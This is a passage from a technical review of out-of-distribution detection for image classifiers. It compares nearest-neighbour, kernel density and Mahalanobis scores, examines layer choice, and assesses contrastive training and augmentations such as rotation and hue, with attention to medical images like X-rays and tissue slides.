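Nearest-neighbour scoring compares the image with the training images themselves instead of summarising each class. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, scale every feature vector to length 1 and measure the distance to the $k$-th closest training image:

$$s_{k\text{NN}}(x)=\left\lVert \hat f(x)-\hat f(x_{(k)})\right\rVert,\qquad \hat f(x)=\frac{f(x)}{\lVert f(x)\rVert}$$

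The method does not assume that features follow a Gaussian distribution. Sun and colleagues ran a statistical test on their network's features and rejected that assumption for every class.

For vectors of length 1, the squared distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine similarity, so ranking the training images by distance is the same as ranking them by cosine similarity, the measure used in contrastive training. Scaling the vectors to length 1 lowered FPR@95, here the share of OOD images accepted as familiar, by 61 percentage points. Familiar images had longer feature vectors in that network, so without scaling, their vectors could be far apart even when they pointed in similar directions.

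Sun and colleagues used $k=50$ for CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images, and $k=1{,}000$ for ImageNet. Such values could make even a typical case of a rare disease look unfamiliar. If a condition has only 20 training images and $k$ is 50, the 50th neighbour has to come from another condition. A $k$ of 1 avoids this, but then a single corrupted training image can make similarly corrupted images look familiar.

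Kernel density estimation uses all the training images, but gives the closest ones the most weight. With a Gaussian kernel, the estimated density at an image is

$$\hat p(x)=\frac{1}{N(2\pi h^2)^{n/2}}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert f(x)-f(x_i)\rVert^2}{2h^2}\right)$$

and the OOD score is $-\log\hat p(x)$. The bandwidth $h$ sets how quickly a training image's influence fades with distance. At a bandwidth of 1, a training image at distance 1 contributes 4.5 times as much as one at distance 2. At 0.5 it contributes about 400 times as much, so the score depends almost entirely on the closest images. Keshtmand and colleagues use kernel density as a label-free alternative to class-wise Mahalanobis distance.

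| Score | Main assumption | Needs labelled images? |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | Unfamiliar images leave the classifier undecided | Yes, to train the classifier |
| Energy | Unfamiliar images produce low logits | Yes, to train the classifier |
| Class-wise Mahalanobis | Each class forms one Gaussian cloud | Yes, to fit each class |
| Relative Mahalanobis | Classes share one covariance matrix, and a single Gaussian describes the background | Yes, to fit each class |
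| $k$-th nearest neighbour | Unfamiliar images lie farther from the training images | No |
| Kernel density | Unfamiliar images lie where training images are sparse | No |

### Too few images and correlated features

Class-wise Mahalanobis distance needs many training images per class. If a class has only two images, each described by two features, both lie on a line. Their estimated variance perpendicular to that line is zero, so the formula would divide by zero for any image off the line. In general, the features of $N_c$ images can vary in at most $N_c-1$ directions. Roy and colleagues' skin classifier uses 512 features, so each condition needs at least 513 training images before its covariance matrix can be inverted, and far more for a reliable estimate.

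Winkens and colleagues used 6,144 features, and CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class. Each class covariance matrix therefore had at least 1,145 directions with an estimated variance of zero, and the paper does not explain how they inverted it.

Sharing one covariance matrix across classes makes the estimate more stable because it uses all the images, but it also gives a rare condition the spread of the common ones, whether or not it varies in the same way. Another remedy, shrinkage, adds a small constant to the variance in every direction so that none is zero. The choice of constant can then determine the score. In a direction with no estimated variance, a displacement of 0.1 adds 1 to the squared distance if the constant is 0.01, and 100 if it is 0.0001.

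Strongly correlated features make the score unstable even when there are enough images. Suppose two features each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.99. The squared distance from the centre is about 1 for the point (1,1), which fits the correlation, and 200 for the point (1,−1), which goes against it. If the developer estimated the correlation as 0.98 instead, the second distance would fall to 100.

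Trained networks can have extremely correlated features. Yang, Kar and colleagues calculated an effective rank of 5.2 for their colon-slide classifier, which means the variance of its 2,048 features was spread as if over about five independent directions. Nearest-neighbour and kernel density scores avoid inverting a matrix, but correlation affects them too. If ten features all vary with brightness, for example, a change in brightness counts ten times in the squared distance.

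### Features of different lengths

Müller and Hein compared 44 networks trained to classify ImageNet photographs to find out why Mahalanobis distance works well with some networks and badly with others. In the networks where it worked badly, the lengths of the feature vectors often varied much more than the Gaussian model predicts, both within and between classes. In one network they examined closely, images with longer features got higher OOD scores whether or not they were familiar, and many OOD images passed as familiar because their features were short.

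Their remedy is to scale every feature vector to length 1 before computing the means and covariance matrix. This improved detection for 41 of the 44 networks. The improvement was especially large for a network with supervised contrastive training, whose average FPR@95 (the share of OOD images accepted as familiar) fell from 95.5% to 44.5%. One plausible reason is that the contrastive loss compares only the directions of features, so it does not directly control their length. Scaling made a standard network of the same design slightly worse, raising its average FPR@95 from 49.5% to 52.0%.

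Black or single-colour images often produce short features, so the unscaled score can miss them. One CLIP-based detector failed 14 of 17 tests on simple synthetic images without scaling and none with it. Sun and colleagues noted that familiar images tend to have longer features, but Müller and Hein found that this does not hold for all networks. A detector that treats short features as a sign that an image is out-of-distribution could therefore work with one encoder and fail with another.

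Something similar may happen outside imaging. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) tested Mahalanobis distance on altered recordings of brain activity. Mahalanobis distance beat other classifier-based scores on several alterations but did worse than chance when a filter removed the low frequencies. Perhaps the filter removed so much of the signal that the feature vectors became shorter and moved closer to the class centres.

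### Choosing a layer

A network processes an image in a series of layers, and a developer can take features from any of them. In a typical convolutional network, each unit in the first layer receives input from only a small patch of the image, such as 3 × 3 pixels. It can respond to a colour, an edge or texture, but not to the shape of an organ. A unit in the third such layer covers 7 × 7 pixels, and later layers combine information from much of the image. The last features feed directly into the classifier, so cross-entropy training favours information that separates the diagnoses. Early layers often retain colour and texture because later layers use them.

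The best layer for detection therefore depends on the shift. According to *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026), blur mainly disturbs low-level features, while elastic distortion, which warps shapes, disturbs higher-level ones. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also found that early layers were promising for covariate shift, but that no single layer worked for every shift.

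Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023), in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, measured how the choice of layer affects detection on chest X-rays. They trained a network to detect pleural effusion on X-rays without medical devices, then tested it on X-rays of patients with pacemakers. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 57.1% at the last hidden layer, little better than guessing, and 75.1% at the best layer. For a network trained only on men and tested on women, the figures were 55.6% and 72.2%, with a different best layer. Both best layers were chosen using the OOD images themselves, so a hospital could not count on finding them in advance.

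Adding up the distances from all layers avoids having to choose one, but a poor layer can worsen detection. For pacemakers, the sum gave an AUROC of 64.5%, and leaving out the last hidden layer raised it to 71.4%. Layers with more channels tend to produce larger distances, so Hong and colleagues describe a correction that divides each distance by the number of channels. Winkens and colleagues used only the final encoder features because finding the best weights for several layers would have required labelled OOD images.

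Rai and colleagues used only familiar images to choose layers in two medical models similar to CLIP. They picked the combination of layers whose scores on those images were most tightly concentrated. For one model, early layers worked best on tissue slides and middle layers on brain MRI. On far-OOD images for the brain MRI task, that model's final layer had an AUROC of 8.6%, and the chosen combination reached 99.2%. But with the other model, the same procedure lowered the AUROC for near-OOD tissue slides from 52.7% to 36.4%. Concentrated scores on familiar images evidently don't guarantee that unfamiliar images will score differently.

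Anthony and Kamnitsas suggest running separate detectors at several depths and flagging an image if any one of them flags it. With four detectors, this gave a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on familiar and OOD images) of 71.4% on pacemakers and female patients together, compared with 68.1% for the best weighted sum of layers. They again used the OOD images to set the thresholds. If a hospital set them from familiar images and allowed each detector a 5% false alarm rate, it could flag up to 20% of its ordinary scans.

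## Does contrastive training keep what a classifier discards?

A score can only detect differences that the encoder records. If two images have the same features, every score rates them equally unfamiliar, however different they look. Winkens and colleagues argue that ordinary classifiers lose many of the differences that detection needs, and that contrastive training preserves them. Their argument has four premises:

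1. Cross-entropy training gives an encoder no reason to keep more information than it needs to separate the listed classes.
2. Unfamiliar images often differ from familiar ones in the information that such an encoder drops.
3. Contrastive training makes the encoder keep more, because it has to tell apart even images of the same class.
4. A score computed from these richer features can pick up the difference.

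They illustrate the argument with points on a plane. Two classes differ in their first coordinate, $x_1$, so a network can separate them without using the second, $x_2$. If it ignores $x_2$, a familiar point at (1, 0) and an OOD point at (1, 10) have identical features. Contrastive training also requires the network to distinguish points within the same class, say (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.3), and it can only do that by keeping $x_2$. In their demonstration, contrastive training raised the AUROC from 67% to 100%.

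The example shows that the mechanism can work, but its design guarantees the second premise, because the OOD points differ in the coordinate that the classifier ignores. The example also has only one coordinate to recover, whereas a real image has many properties unrelated to its class, and most of them may be useless for detecting a given kind of unfamiliar image.

### The method

Winkens and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, at three times its usual width. They used the contrastive loss alone for 1,000 passes through the training set, then the joint loss for 100 passes on CIFAR-10 or 200 on CIFAR-100. In the joint loss, the classification loss was weighted 100 times as heavily as the contrastive loss. They computed the OOD scores from class-wise Gaussians.

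The classification loss used label smoothing, which replaces the usual target of 100% for the correct class with something slightly lower. In its standard form, with $K$ classes, the target for class $c$ is

$$q_c=(1-\alpha)\,[c=y]+\frac{\alpha}{K}$$

where $[c=y]$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Winkens and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.01 for CIFAR-10, which makes the target 99.1% for the correct class and 0.1% for each of the other nine. Without smoothing, the network can always reduce its loss a little further by raising the correct logit. With smoothing, the loss is lowest when the correct logit exceeds the others by log(0.991/0.001), or about 6.9, and a larger gap makes it worse. Images of the same class therefore tend to end up close together, which should suit a score that treats each class as one compact cloud.

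In the joint loss, the contrastive part pushes images apart even within a class, while the classification part groups them by class. The balance between the two mattered most when the familiar and OOD images were similar. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar set and CIFAR-10 as OOD, raising the classification weight from 0.1 to 100 increased the AUROC from 72.1% to 78.6%. Winkens and colleagues suspect that the large weight mainly compensates for the different scales of the two losses.

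Detection also worked better at a higher temperature than the one Chen and colleagues had found best for classifying ImageNet. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as OOD, the AUROC was 92.9% at temperatures of 0.5 and 1, and 91.8% at 0.1. At 0.01 it fell to 49.5%, no better than guessing.

### Results and ablation

The full method's results were among the best in 2020, with an AUROC of 92.9% for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, 78.3% for the reverse, and 99.5% for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. It averaged 90.2% across the three, slightly above the 89.1% of outlier exposure, which trains on known OOD examples. Outlier exposure did better on the first pair, at 93.3%.

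The detector still made many errors at an AUROC of 92.9%. Its FPR@95 on that pair, apparently the share of CIFAR-100 images it accepted as familiar, was 39.9%, down from 67.1% without contrastive training or label smoothing.

The ablation removes parts of the method to see what each contributes, and its results complicate the explanation. The table gives AUROC in percent, with the familiar dataset named first. The last two rows compare the full method at ordinary width with an earlier Mahalanobis detector.

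| Training | CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 / SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide network, neither addition | 81.1 | 63.9 | 96.7 |
| Wide network, label smoothing only | 90.8 | 74.1 | 99.2 |
| Wide network, contrastive training only | 90.9 | 72.1 | 98.8 |
| Wide network, both | 92.9 | 78.3 | 99.5 |
| Ordinary width, both | 89.8 | 74.2 | 97.8 |
| Earlier Mahalanobis detector | 88.2 | 77.5 | 99.1 |

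On the first pair, contrastive training adds 9.8 points to the plain network but only 2.1 to one that already uses label smoothing. On the reverse pair, it adds 8.2 and 4.2 points. The gains with smoothing are much larger than the variation between runs, so contrastive training does add something that label smoothing doesn't. But label smoothing achieves most of the improvement without training the network to distinguish images within a class, which the argument about discarded information doesn't explain.

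Winkens and colleagues trained each version five times and recorded where each OOD image ranked among the familiar test images. For the plain classifier on the first pair, the standard deviation of an image's percentile rank across runs averaged 20.7 points. They suggest that a plain classifier learns the features needed for near-OOD detection only by chance. Contrastive training reduced the variation to 12.5 points, but label smoothing reduced it almost as much, to 12.8. Using both reduced it to 10.6.

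Contrastive training helped most with images that classifiers easily confuse with the familiar classes, raising the AUROC by 18 points, but it still failed on some of them. CIFAR-10 includes cars and trucks, and the contrastive network often scored pickup trucks and buses from CIFAR-100 as familiar. Winkens and colleagues published the 12 worst mistakes of each network. The contrastive network did better on most of the plain network's mistakes, but the plain network did better on nine of the contrastive network's 12. The plain network scored one pickup truck as more unfamiliar than 49% of the familiar test images, while the contrastive network scored it as more unfamiliar than only 8%. Choosing each network's worst mistakes favours the other network, so neither set measures overall performance, but they show that contrastive training can make a particular image harder to detect.

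### Why tighter classes might help

Winkens and colleagues say that label smoothing tightens the class clusters. Suppose a class has a variance of 1 in some direction and an OOD image lies 2 units from the class centre along that direction, so its squared Mahalanobis distance is 4. If training shrinks the variance to 0.25 and the OOD image stays where it is, the squared distance rises to 16. But if training also pulls the OOD image towards the centre, the increase is smaller or disappears.

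Later studies disagree about which effect dominates. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, studied neural collapse, the tendency of each class's features to shrink towards a single point late in training. Label smoothing intensifies it. They trained networks on 100 ImageNet categories, using an encoder designed to resist collapse followed by a projector designed to encourage it. In one network, the energy score misclassified 87.6% of OOD images as familiar when computed from the encoder and 65.1% when computed from the projector. The projector's features were much worse for learning new categories, with an error of 66.4% compared with 41.9% for the encoder's. This higher error is consistent with the idea that collapse discards information, even though the projector was better for detection.

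Even there, collapse cannot be the whole explanation. In a small vision transformer, Harun and colleagues' design reduced the share of OOD images accepted from 90.2% to 83.2%, even though the classes were slightly less tightly clustered than in the ordinary version.

Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, found the opposite effect with CenterLoss, a penalty on the distance between each image's features and its class average. Adding it to a CIFAR-10 classifier improved accuracy but lowered the average AUROC from 94.8% to 93.7%. The drop in AUROC is small, and the detector had also trained on some house-number images, one of the three kinds of OOD image in the test. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) identifies the compression caused by neural collapse as the root cause of classifiers' blindness to simple geometric structure.

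The different scores may explain some of the disagreement. Harun and colleagues used energy, while Ray's detector used Mahalanobis distance, which requires a meaningful estimate of the variation within classes. Extreme collapse could leave too little variation to estimate. The mild smoothing that Winkens and colleagues used may have tightened the classes without removing too much of this variation.

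Label smoothing may also make a clinical system worse at selective classification, in which a model abstains when it is likely to be wrong. *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (2024) is about this problem, as its title indicates. A hospital would want to check that a change made to detect unfamiliar images doesn't make the confidence scores on familiar ones less useful.

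### The unusually wide network

Most earlier methods used smaller networks, so width is a possible confound. It cannot explain the differences among the first four rows of the table, which all come from the same wide design, but it does affect the comparison with earlier work. At ordinary width, the full method still beat the earlier Mahalanobis detector on the first pair, 89.8% to 88.2%, but scored lower on the other two. On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, its 74.2% was even below the 77.1% reported for the maximum softmax probability. The earlier Mahalanobis detector had the advantage of tuning on labelled OOD images, which the method of Winkens and colleagues did not use.

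They reply that contrastive training creates additional features and needs the capacity to store them. They add that the Mahalanobis approach doesn't benefit from a larger network, as their plain wide network shows. The results for different widths are compatible with this. On the first pair, doubling the width raised the AUROC to 92.7%, and widening the network further made almost no difference.

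This reply is incomplete, though, because the ablation has no ordinary-width network trained the same way with label smoothing alone. The wide network with label smoothing alone had an AUROC of 90.8%, well above the earlier detector's 88.2%, so width may help a smoothed classifier too.

The plain wide network was also a weak baseline. Its 81.1% was below the 86.4% that earlier work reported for the maximum softmax probability on the same pair. The scoring rule may be partly responsible, since each class had fewer images than features. If so, some of the large gain from either addition came from making the features easier to fit with a Gaussian. The 2.1 to 4.2 points that contrastive training added to the smoothed network on the two CIFAR pairs are a safer estimate of its benefit.

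### How much does a classifier discard?

The first premise holds exactly in a simple linear model. Yang and colleagues, in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, write an image as $x=ya+s$, where $y$ is +1 or −1 depending on the class, $a$ is the direction in which the classes differ, and $s$ is everything unrelated to the class. The encoder is a matrix $A$, the classifier a vector $w$, and training minimises

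$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1+e^{-y\,w^{\top}Ax}\right)\right]+\frac{\gamma}{2}\left(\lVert w\rVert^2+\lVert A\rVert^2\right)$$

The first term is the classification loss and the second penalises large weights. Any part of $A$ that responds to directions perpendicular to $a$ adds to the penalty without helping to predict $y$, so that part is zero in the best solution. If an unfamiliar image differs from a familiar one by a shift $\delta$ perpendicular to $a$, the two images have the same features, because $A\delta=0$. In the example on the plane, $a$ points along $x_1$ and $\delta$ along $x_2$.

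*Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the same group, proves a more general result about classifiers trained on a single kind of image, such as X-rays. Every training image is an X-ray, so knowing this doesn't help to choose between diagnoses. If training finds the most compressed features that still predict the label, those features contain no information about whether the image is an X-ray. Real training may not compress the features this far, and the group acknowledges that its experiments don't measure the lost information directly.

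Li and colleagues trained a network on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Training had not required it to learn what distinguishes a cat from a dog, and the features of the two overlapped heavily. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing.

*Beyond the Class Subspace* isolates the effect of supervised training better by testing the same network before and after it. Yang and colleagues started from DINOv2, which had learned from diverse images without labels, and trained it to classify eight narrow image sets, including colon and kidney tissue. They used Mahalanobis distance computed from the network's features for detection. After the training, the average AUROC for detecting entirely different kinds of image fell from 99.6% to 91.4%, but for images of classes withheld from training it rose from 62.3% to 72.7%. A classifier's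 features are therefore not simply a poorer version of general ones.

The loss was far from complete, and for the medical sets it depended on the score. After supervised training on kidney tissue, with each score set to catch 95% of the images from other domains, Mahalanobis distance wrongly flagged only 0.2% of familiar images, while the energy score wrongly flagged 64.4%. The features evidently still distinguished kidney tissue from other kinds of image, but the classifier's outputs barely reflected the difference.

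These experiments also support the second premise, because the unfamiliar images usually deviated along directions that carry little class information. Some trace of what the classifier suppresses therefore tends to remain.

### Do contrastive features work better?

Keshtmand and colleagues tested contrastive training without the later supervised stage. They trained a ResNet-50 with cross-entropy, with MoCo (instance discrimination) and with the supervised contrastive loss. They then scored the features with class-wise Mahalanobis distance, which uses labels, and with kernel density, which doesn't. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, the AUROC in percent was:

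| Training | SVHN, kernel density | SVHN, Mahalanobis | CIFAR-100, kernel density | CIFAR-100, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 95.0 | 89.1 | 88.3 | 87.5 |
| MoCo | 57.4 | 90.8 | 57.6 | 78.4 |
| Supervised contrastive | 96.2 | 95.0 | 88.2 | 90.2 |

With Mahalanobis distance, MoCo was slightly better than cross-entropy at detecting house numbers, which look nothing like the familiar images, and much worse at detecting CIFAR-100, which contains similar objects. Keshtmand and colleagues conclude that instance discrimination suits far-OOD detection but not near-OOD detection. The far-OOD results only partly support this. Cross-entropy with kernel density reached 95.0% on house numbers, well above MoCo's best result. When CIFAR-100 was the familiar set and handwritten digits were OOD, MoCo with Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 39.8%, worse than guessing and far below cross-entropy's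 65.6%.

To test whether contrastive features are richer, they measured how evenly the features' variance was spread across directions. On every training set, MoCo had the most directions with substantial variance, which supports the third premise. Supervised contrastive training had more than cross-entropy on every set except CIFAR-100. Winkens and colleagues had expected this richness to help with near-OOD images, but MoCo was the worst at detecting them.

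Keshtmand and colleagues' explanation depends on how each score treats the extra directions. Suppose the familiar images of one class have a variance of 0.01 in a direction that separates the classes, and a variance of 1 in each of 50 other directions preserved by contrastive training. An image of an unseen class is shifted by 1 in the first direction and otherwise looks ordinary. The squared Euclidean distance of familiar images from the class centre averages about 50 and commonly varies by 10 either way, so an extra 1 is too small to detect. Squared Mahalanobis distance divides that 1 by 0.01, which adds 100 to an average of about 51. Kernel density relies on Euclidean distance, which could explain why MoCo's AUROC on house numbers was 57.4% with kernel density and 90.8% with Mahalanobis distance.

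Labels help only if the encoder has a direction that separates the classes well. Keshtmand and colleagues measured how much the features of each class differed from those of the whole dataset. On CIFAR-10, the total difference was 44 for MoCo and 194 for supervised contrastive training. MoCo's classes were much less distinct, so an image of an unseen class could easily fall among them. OOD images also tended to be confused with the least distinctive familiar class.

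The comparison probably understates what instance discrimination can do. Keshtmand and colleagues trained for 300 passes instead of 1,000, and they scored the same 128 numbers that the contrastive loss compares. Winkens and colleagues took their features from before the projection head, where more information survives. Still, MoCo's weakness on similar classes fits the finding by Winkens and colleagues that giving the classification loss more weight improved detection on their hardest pair.

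### Keeping more, and finding what matters

Supervised contrastive training was the most consistent method in the CIFAR-10 comparison, but its advantage did not carry over to narrow image sets. In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 85.9% on images from other domains with supervised contrastive training and 91.2% with cross-entropy. For withheld classes, the figures were 60.2% and 72.4%. A possible difference in starting weights weakens this evidence against contrastive training. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang and colleagues trained the supervised contrastive network from scratch but started the cross-entropy network from ImageNet weights, and *Beyond the Class Subspace* uses the same contrastive settings.

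In the later paper, Yang and colleagues also tested whether restoring discarded information helps, though not by contrastive training. They took DINOv2's features, removed the directions that separate the class averages, and trained a classifier to predict what remained as well as the label. With Mahalanobis distance, the average AUROC rose from 91.2% to 95.6% for images from other domains and from 72.4% to 77.6% for withheld classes. Average classification accuracy improved slightly. This is good evidence for the central idea of Winkens and colleagues, that keeping more information than the labels require can make a classifier better at detection. But the extra information came from a network trained on a wide variety of images. Contrastive training on a hospital's own images lacks that outside source, and its augmentations also train the encoder to ignore some differences.

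The fourth premise, that a score can detect the difference, is the hardest to defend in general. Li and colleagues tested it on four networks trained to classify ImageNet. For each OOD dataset, they trained a linear classifier to distinguish that dataset's features from those of familiar images, an advantage no ordinary detector has. On the harder datasets, even this classifier could not fully separate the two. They call the remaining error irreducible for any feature-based method, although a non-linear classifier might reduce it.

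They then computed Mahalanobis distance using only the directions that worked best for each OOD dataset. The AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average, so the full set of features contained useful information that irrelevant directions obscured. But the best directions for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others. None of these networks were trained contrastively, but contrastive training faces the same problem, since every extra property an encoder keeps may make one kind of unfamiliar image easier to detect and another harder. A hospital that doesn't know which unfamiliar images it will receive can't choose the right directions in advance.

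## What augmentations teach the encoder to ignore

Contrastive training preserves differences between images but not between altered copies of the same image, so the encoder learns to ignore whatever the augmentations vary. If an unfamiliar image differs from familiar ones only in such a property, that difference may barely appear in its features.

Laboratories stain pathology slides to make the cells visible, and the shade varies from one laboratory to another. SimCLR's augmentations include colour changes, and *CSI* (Tack, Mo and colleagues, 2020) uses the same kinds of augmentation. According to the appendix to *CSI*, each copy of an image has an 80% chance of a random change in hue, brightness and saturation, and a 20% chance of conversion to greyscale. Both copies keep their original colours in only about 3% of pairs. Stain is therefore a poor clue to which copies match, so training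 favours tissue structure.

Suppose one direction in feature space encodes stain. Slides from the training laboratory vary along it with a standard deviation of 1, and unrelated variation adds a standard deviation of 0.1. A new laboratory's average slide lies 5 units from the training mean, at a squared Mahalanobis distance of 25/(1 + 0.01), or about 24.8. Suppose contrastive training then cuts the response to stain to 1% of its former strength and leaves the unrelated variation unchanged. The squared distance falls to 0.05²/(0.01² + 0.1²), or about 0.25, so the slide no longer stands out from the training data. If only stain varied in that direction, the Mahalanobis distance would not change, because the standard deviation would shrink in proportion to the shift.

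Failing to flag a slide in a new stain does no harm if the classifier uses the same features as the detector and the stain has no bearing on the diagnosis. The slide's features are nearly the same as they would have been in the old stain, so the classifier gives the same diagnosis.

A change in stain is dangerous when it affects the classifier but the detector ignores it. This can happen if a hospital adds a contrastive detector to a classifier that has its own encoder. Even if the two share features, a small change in those features can alter the diagnosis when the classifier gives a large weight to the direction of the change. Colour can also be diagnostic evidence. Chun, Yu and colleagues (2024) note in *Automated Screening of Precancerous Cervical Cells Through Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* that the colour of cervical cells helps determine their clinical significance. An encoder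 that ignores colour loses this information, as well as any warning that the colour is unusual.

Without the colour changes, the network could match two crops of one slide by their shared stain and learn little about the cells. Tack and colleagues found that, on small everyday photographs, removing the random colour changes lowered SimCLR's average AUROC from 87.9% to 78.8%. Removing greyscale lowered it to 78.4%, and removing crops to 55.7%.

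Crops and flips can also teach the encoder to ignore medically important differences. A crop may keep as little as 8% of the image, so one copy of a chest X-ray may show a small nodule that the other misses. Training still favors similar features for both copies. The recipe also flips half of all copies from left to right. In situs inversus, a rare condition, the heart and other organs are on the opposite side from usual, so the X-ray resembles a mirror image of a normal one. Flipping trains the encoder to treat these X-rays like normal ones.

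### Treating rotated copies as different images

CSI ("contrasting shifted instances") trains the encoder to distinguish certain alterations by treating the altered copies as different images. Tack and colleagues use rotations of 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. They put all four versions of each photograph into the batch and apply SimCLR as usual, with two randomly augmented copies of each version. An upright copy of a car matches only the other upright copy, and the six copies of the same car in other orientations are negatives.

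CSI also trains a small classifier to name the rotation. The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CSI}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimCLR}}\Big(\bigcup_{S}\mathcal{B}_S\Big)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[-\log p(S\mid \tilde x_S)\right]$$

where $\mathcal{B}_S$ is the batch after rotation $S$, $\tilde x_S$ is an augmented copy of an image rotated by $S$, and $p$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct rotation. Tack and colleagues set the weight $\lambda$ to 1. They regard the rotated photographs as stand-ins for OOD images, which the encoder has to separate from ordinary ones.

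The score starts from a measure of familiarity:

$$s_{\text{con}}(x)=\max_m\,\mathrm{sim}(z(x_m),z(x))\cdot\lVert z(x)\rVert$$

The detection score is the cosine similarity to the nearest training image $x_m$, multiplied by the length of the projection head's output. Familiar images had longer outputs, even though the loss compares only directions. Tack and colleagues suspect that lengthening the outputs is an easy way to reduce the relative distance between two augmented copies of the same image.

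CSI calculates this measure in all four orientations and adds the rotation classifier's logit for the correct answer. With the sign reversed, so that a higher score means a more unfamiliar image,

$$s_{\text{CSI}}(x)=-\sum_{S}\left[\lambda_S^{\text{con}}\,s_{\text{con}}(S(x))+\lambda_S^{\text{cls}}\,W_S f(S(x))\right]$$

Here $W_S f(S(x))$ is the logit for rotation $S$, and the two $\lambda_S$ constants scale each term to average 1 on the training images. An image scores as unfamiliar if it resembles no training image in the same orientation, or if the classifier cannot identify its orientation.

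Tack and colleagues trained a network on one CIFAR-10 class at a time and treated the other nine as OOD. The mean AUROC was 94.3%, compared with 90.1% for the best earlier method, which predicted rotations and shifts in position. Cars were the easiest class at 99.1% and cats the hardest at 86.4%. A network trained on cats had an AUROC of only 67.0% on dogs.

The same experiments test the invariance problem directly by using one alteration in both ways. The table gives mean AUROC in percent over the ten classes. Plain SimCLR, whose augmentations already include greyscale, scored 87.9%.

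| Alteration | Altered copies match | Altered copies count as different |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 76.5 | 94.3 |
| Shuffled image patches | 73.1 | 90.7 |
| Noise | 85.5 | 89.3 |
| Blur | 88.0 | 89.2 |
| Greyscale | 87.9 | 88.3 |

Training the encoder to ignore rotation lowered the detection score by 11 points, while training it to detect rotation raised the score by six. Training it to separate grey copies from coloured ones worked about as well as training it to match them, which is encouraging for stained tissue. Tack and colleagues did not try separating copies with random hue changes, which are closer to a change of stain.

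### Images without a natural "up"

Rotation suits photographs of cars and horses because these objects usually appear upright. Tack and colleagues propose checking an alteration in advance by training plain SimCLR and measuring how well its score separates altered images from the originals. The AUROC was 85.2% for rotated CIFAR-10 photographs.

Tissue can lie on a slide at any angle, so a rotated patch is as plausible as the original. On a new patch, the rotation classifier can only pick one of the four rotations at random, unless the scanner leaves a directional mark such as faint stripes. The contrastive loss still pushes the four versions apart, so the encoder uses up features on orientation, which is meaningless here.

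The closest evidence in *CSI* comes from textures, with texture photographs as the familiar images and textiles as OOD. The AUROC for telling rotated textures from the originals was 50.6%, about the same as guessing, and training CSI with rotation lowered the AUROC on textiles from 70.3% to 65.9%. Noisy textures were easier to tell from the originals, at 75.7%, and training with noise raised the AUROC on textiles to 80.1%. For histology, a developer could treat recoloured copies as different images during training, which should make new stains easier to detect, including harmless ones.

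The survey *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Medical Imaging* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar contrast between X-rays, which mainly show projected structures, and tissue slides, which show fine textures. Rotation makes more sense for a chest X-ray than for a tissue slide because a chest X-ray has a natural upright orientation, with the lungs above the diaphragm. But a network can work out the orientation from the ribs and diaphragm, and a small nodule changes neither. Rotation would probably help more with detecting a misdirected image of another body part than with detecting a subtle unseen disease.

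### Hue in cervical-cell images

Chun and colleagues tested rotation and colour augmentations on cervical smears. They collected 150 slides at one hospital, 100 normal and 50 with confirmed or suspected high-grade precancerous changes. They cut 60 of the normal slides into 96,646 tiles and trained three encoders on them. The first used plain SimCLR, the second used three versions of each tile in different hues, and the third used all four rotations of each tile. They then fitted a kernel density estimate to normal tiles and used it to score how unusual each test tile was.

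An external test used 5,256 tiles, half of them abnormal, from a public collection whose colours looked quite different. The density was refitted to normal tiles from that collection, so the test measured whether abnormal cells still stood out among normal ones from the same source, not whether the detector would flag the new source.

| Training | Own hospital, kernel density (AUROC, %) | External, kernel density (AUROC, %) | External, clustering (F1, %) |
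|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SimCLR | 92 | 60 | 87 |
| Hue versions | 95 | 74 | 78 |
| Rotated versions | 89 | 51 | 88 |

On the external tiles, the hue versions raised the AUROC from 60% to 74%, much more than the variation between the four test splits. The differences at the hospital itself were within that variation. In the clustering column, however, hue did worst. This column shows how well four clusters of tiles separated normal from abnormal, using F1, which combines precision and recall. The ranking of whole slides depended on how Chun and colleagues combined the tiles. Plain SimCLR did best when they averaged the tile features, with an AUROC of 89.8%, while rotation did best when they took the maximum of each feature, with 96.9%.

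Chun and colleagues conclude that the hue versions made the encoder less sensitive to colour, but their training design suggests the opposite. They removed hue from the random changes between matching copies. Two matching copies therefore usually shared a hue, while most other tiles in the batch came from a different hue version, so hue helped identify the match. The benefit may instead have come from the wider range of colours in training. Besides differing in colour, the external slides were conventional smears rather than liquid-based preparations, and their finer resolution made the cells look about twice as large.

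### When a class shrinks to a point

Labels can cause a similar loss of information, because supervised contrastive training teaches the encoder to ignore differences within a class. In the extreme case, called class collapse, every image in a class has the same features. A class labelled "pneumonia" may contain bacterial and viral cases, and an encoder that discards the difference between them may also discard the information needed to distinguish a new kind of pneumonia.

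Lee, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning*, study a mixture of two losses:

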